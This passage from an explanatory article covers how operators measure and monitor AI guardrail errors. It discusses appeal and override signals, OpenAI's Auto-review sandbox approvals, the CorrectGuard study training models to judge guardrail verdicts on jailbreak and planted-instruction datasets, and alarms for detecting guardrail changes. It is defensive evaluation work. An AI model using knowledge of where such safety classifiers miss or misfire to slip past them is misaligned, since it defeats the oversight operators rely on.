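Changes in these signals can also mislead. Appeals may fall because wrong flags have become rarer, a redesign hid the appeal button, or the biologists have moved to another product. People also avoid friction without telling anyone. Before OpenAI released Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of the company's own users had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. The approval prompts had failed even if none of those users complained.

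For Auto-review, OpenAI tracks the escalation rate, approvals and rejections, added delay, user overrides, and the commands reviewed most often. The list of commands is probably the most useful for reducing false positives, because a harmless command near the top is a specific problem the operator can fix.

Indirect signals can also help decide which flags to review, provided the operator weights the results by the share of each group reviewed. Reviewers might check all 40 appealed flags and a sample of 360 from the other 1,960. If 30 of the first group and 252 of the second (70%) were wrong, the estimate is 30 + 0.70 × 1,960, or about 1,400 wrong flags. This matches the estimate from the random sample, and the reviewers have also dealt with every appeal.

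### When nobody may read the traffic

Some contracts forbid the operator's staff from reading anything the customer sends. For these cases, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose in *CorrectGuard* to train a second model that estimates how likely each of the guardrail's decisions is to be correct. This model receives the text and the guardrail's verdict, but no information about the guardrail's inner workings. It learns from public data that people are allowed to read, and then runs on the private traffic.

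The researchers used 13 public datasets with about 46,500 examples in total, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in other material, attempts to extract information, and harmless requests. They tested three open guardrails in place of closed commercial ones. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, they trained or prompted each correctness model using 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this for every dataset.

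They compared several kinds of correctness model. One kind was three variants of GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labeled examples. Another was smaller language models that the researchers retrained for the task. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best among these. The cheapest were small networks that read an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning.

Some contracts also forbid other models from reading the text, or any representation that someone could turn back into text. For these contracts, the researchers removed personal details, reduced each of the embedding's 3,072 numbers to its sign, and added random noise. They call the result a fingerprint.

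The baseline is to assume that the guardrail is always right, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. The table shows how many percentage points each correctness model added to the baseline's accuracy, averaged over the 13 datasets.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | GPT-5.4, best variant | Phi-4 | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 58% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 | +0.9 |
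| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +1.2 | +3.1 |

The weakest guardrail, which had the most errors to find, gained the most. Results also varied a lot by dataset and model. The GPT-5.4 variant that added an average of 11.2 points for Qwen3Guard improved on the baseline in only six of the 13 datasets. Llama 3.1, another of the retrained models, worsened results for two of the three guardrails.

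These results are weaker evidence about false positives than the gains suggest. The guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful texts but wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of the harmless ones, so most of their errors were probably misses. Faulkner and colleagues report no gain on LLMail, a set of extraction attempts, or on OpenOrca, the only one of the 13 datasets made up entirely of harmless requests and the closest to ordinary traffic. When a guardrail makes few mistakes on such requests, a correctness model has little to correct and can easily add mistakes of its own.

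On a live service the baseline is much harder to beat. The guardrail in the worked example makes about 1,600 errors in a million decisions, so it is right 99.84% of the time. A correctness model that wrongly marked just 1% of those decisions as errors would make about 10,000 mistakes. Running the model only on the 2,000 flags would make more sense.

Even there, its probabilities wouldn't give a reliable estimate of precision. Among the models that gave probabilities, the lowest average calibration error was about 21 percentage points. If the errors all ran in the same direction, a true precision of 30% could be estimated as 9% or 51%. Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the method to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

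The method is better at ranking decisions. With Phi-4 assessing gpt-oss-safeguard, the highest-scoring fifth of decisions was correct about 37 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring fifth. An operator could accept the highest-ranked decisions and send the rest to a stronger automatic check, if the contract allows one. If up to 15% of the accepted decisions could be wrong, an operator using the best model for each guardrail could accept between 37.5% and 52.0% of all decisions. With a 10% limit, the range fell to between 23.8% and 36.1%. The fingerprints did much worse at that limit, allowing an operator to accept 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and under 2% for the other two guardrails.

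To measure precision directly, the operator still needs some outputs that people are allowed to read. These could come from its own staff's use of the tool or from customers who agree to share theirs. Customers with sensitive work are the least likely to agree, so the measured precision may not apply to them.

### Noticing a sudden change

Labels take days to collect, but a bad update can block thousands of people in an hour. The flag rate gives the quickest warning because it needs no labels. If the daily number of flags has averaged 2,000 with a standard deviation of 150, an alarm set at 2,450, three standard deviations above the average, will rarely go off by chance. The operator should calculate the standard deviation from past days. Assuming that flags are independent would give about 45, and an alarm based on that would go off every time a large customer had a busy day.

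A total can also hide a large change in a small group. If biology flags rise from 20 to 40 a day, the overall count barely moves, but biologists will notice. Separate alarms for each category, language and large customer catch more of these changes, but they also cause more false alarms about the guardrail itself.

Detecting a slow drift takes a longer window. An extra 100 flags a day won't trigger an alarm set at 2,450. But the four-week average should vary by only about 28 if the days are independent, so a rise of 100 is easy to see.

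An operator can't tell from an alarm whether the new flags are wrong. If flags jump from 2,000 to 3,000 overnight, precision may have fallen to 20% because all the extra flags are mistakes, or risen to 53% because the guardrail is catching a new attack. To find out what changed, the operator can send the same set of labeled test cases through the live guardrail every day. If its verdicts on those cases change, the guardrail itself has probably changed, perhaps because a vendor updated it without notice. If they stay the same, the traffic or the protected model is the likelier cause. Reviewers should then label a fresh sample of the flags.

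When the operator plans the change, a direct comparison is more efficient. Both versions run on the same traffic, with the new one in shadow mode, and reviewers label only the outputs on which the two disagree. Suppose the old version flags 2,000 outputs and the new one flags 1,500, with 1,300 flagged by both. Reviewers label 100 of the 700 outputs flagged only by the old version and find 10 violations. They label 100 of the 200 flagged only by the new version and find 40.

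The new version therefore drops about 630 wrong flags and 70 right ones, and adds about 120 wrong flags and 80 right ones. Wrong flags fall by about 510, give or take 45, and precision rises from 30% to about 41%. With only 200 labels, the operator can be confident that wrong flags fell, but can't tell whether recall improved, since the new version could be catching anywhere from about 35 fewer violations to 55 more.

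Weekly samples can miss real changes in precision. With 400 labeled flags a week, a fall from 30% to 25% between two weeks could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of that size four times out of five would take about 1,250 labeled flags in each week.

Individual sessions can give a faster signal. A single Codex turn that reaches OpenAI's limit on denials may only mean that one agent got stuck, but if many users reach the limit within an hour of an update, the operator has good reason to restore the previous version before labeling the denials.
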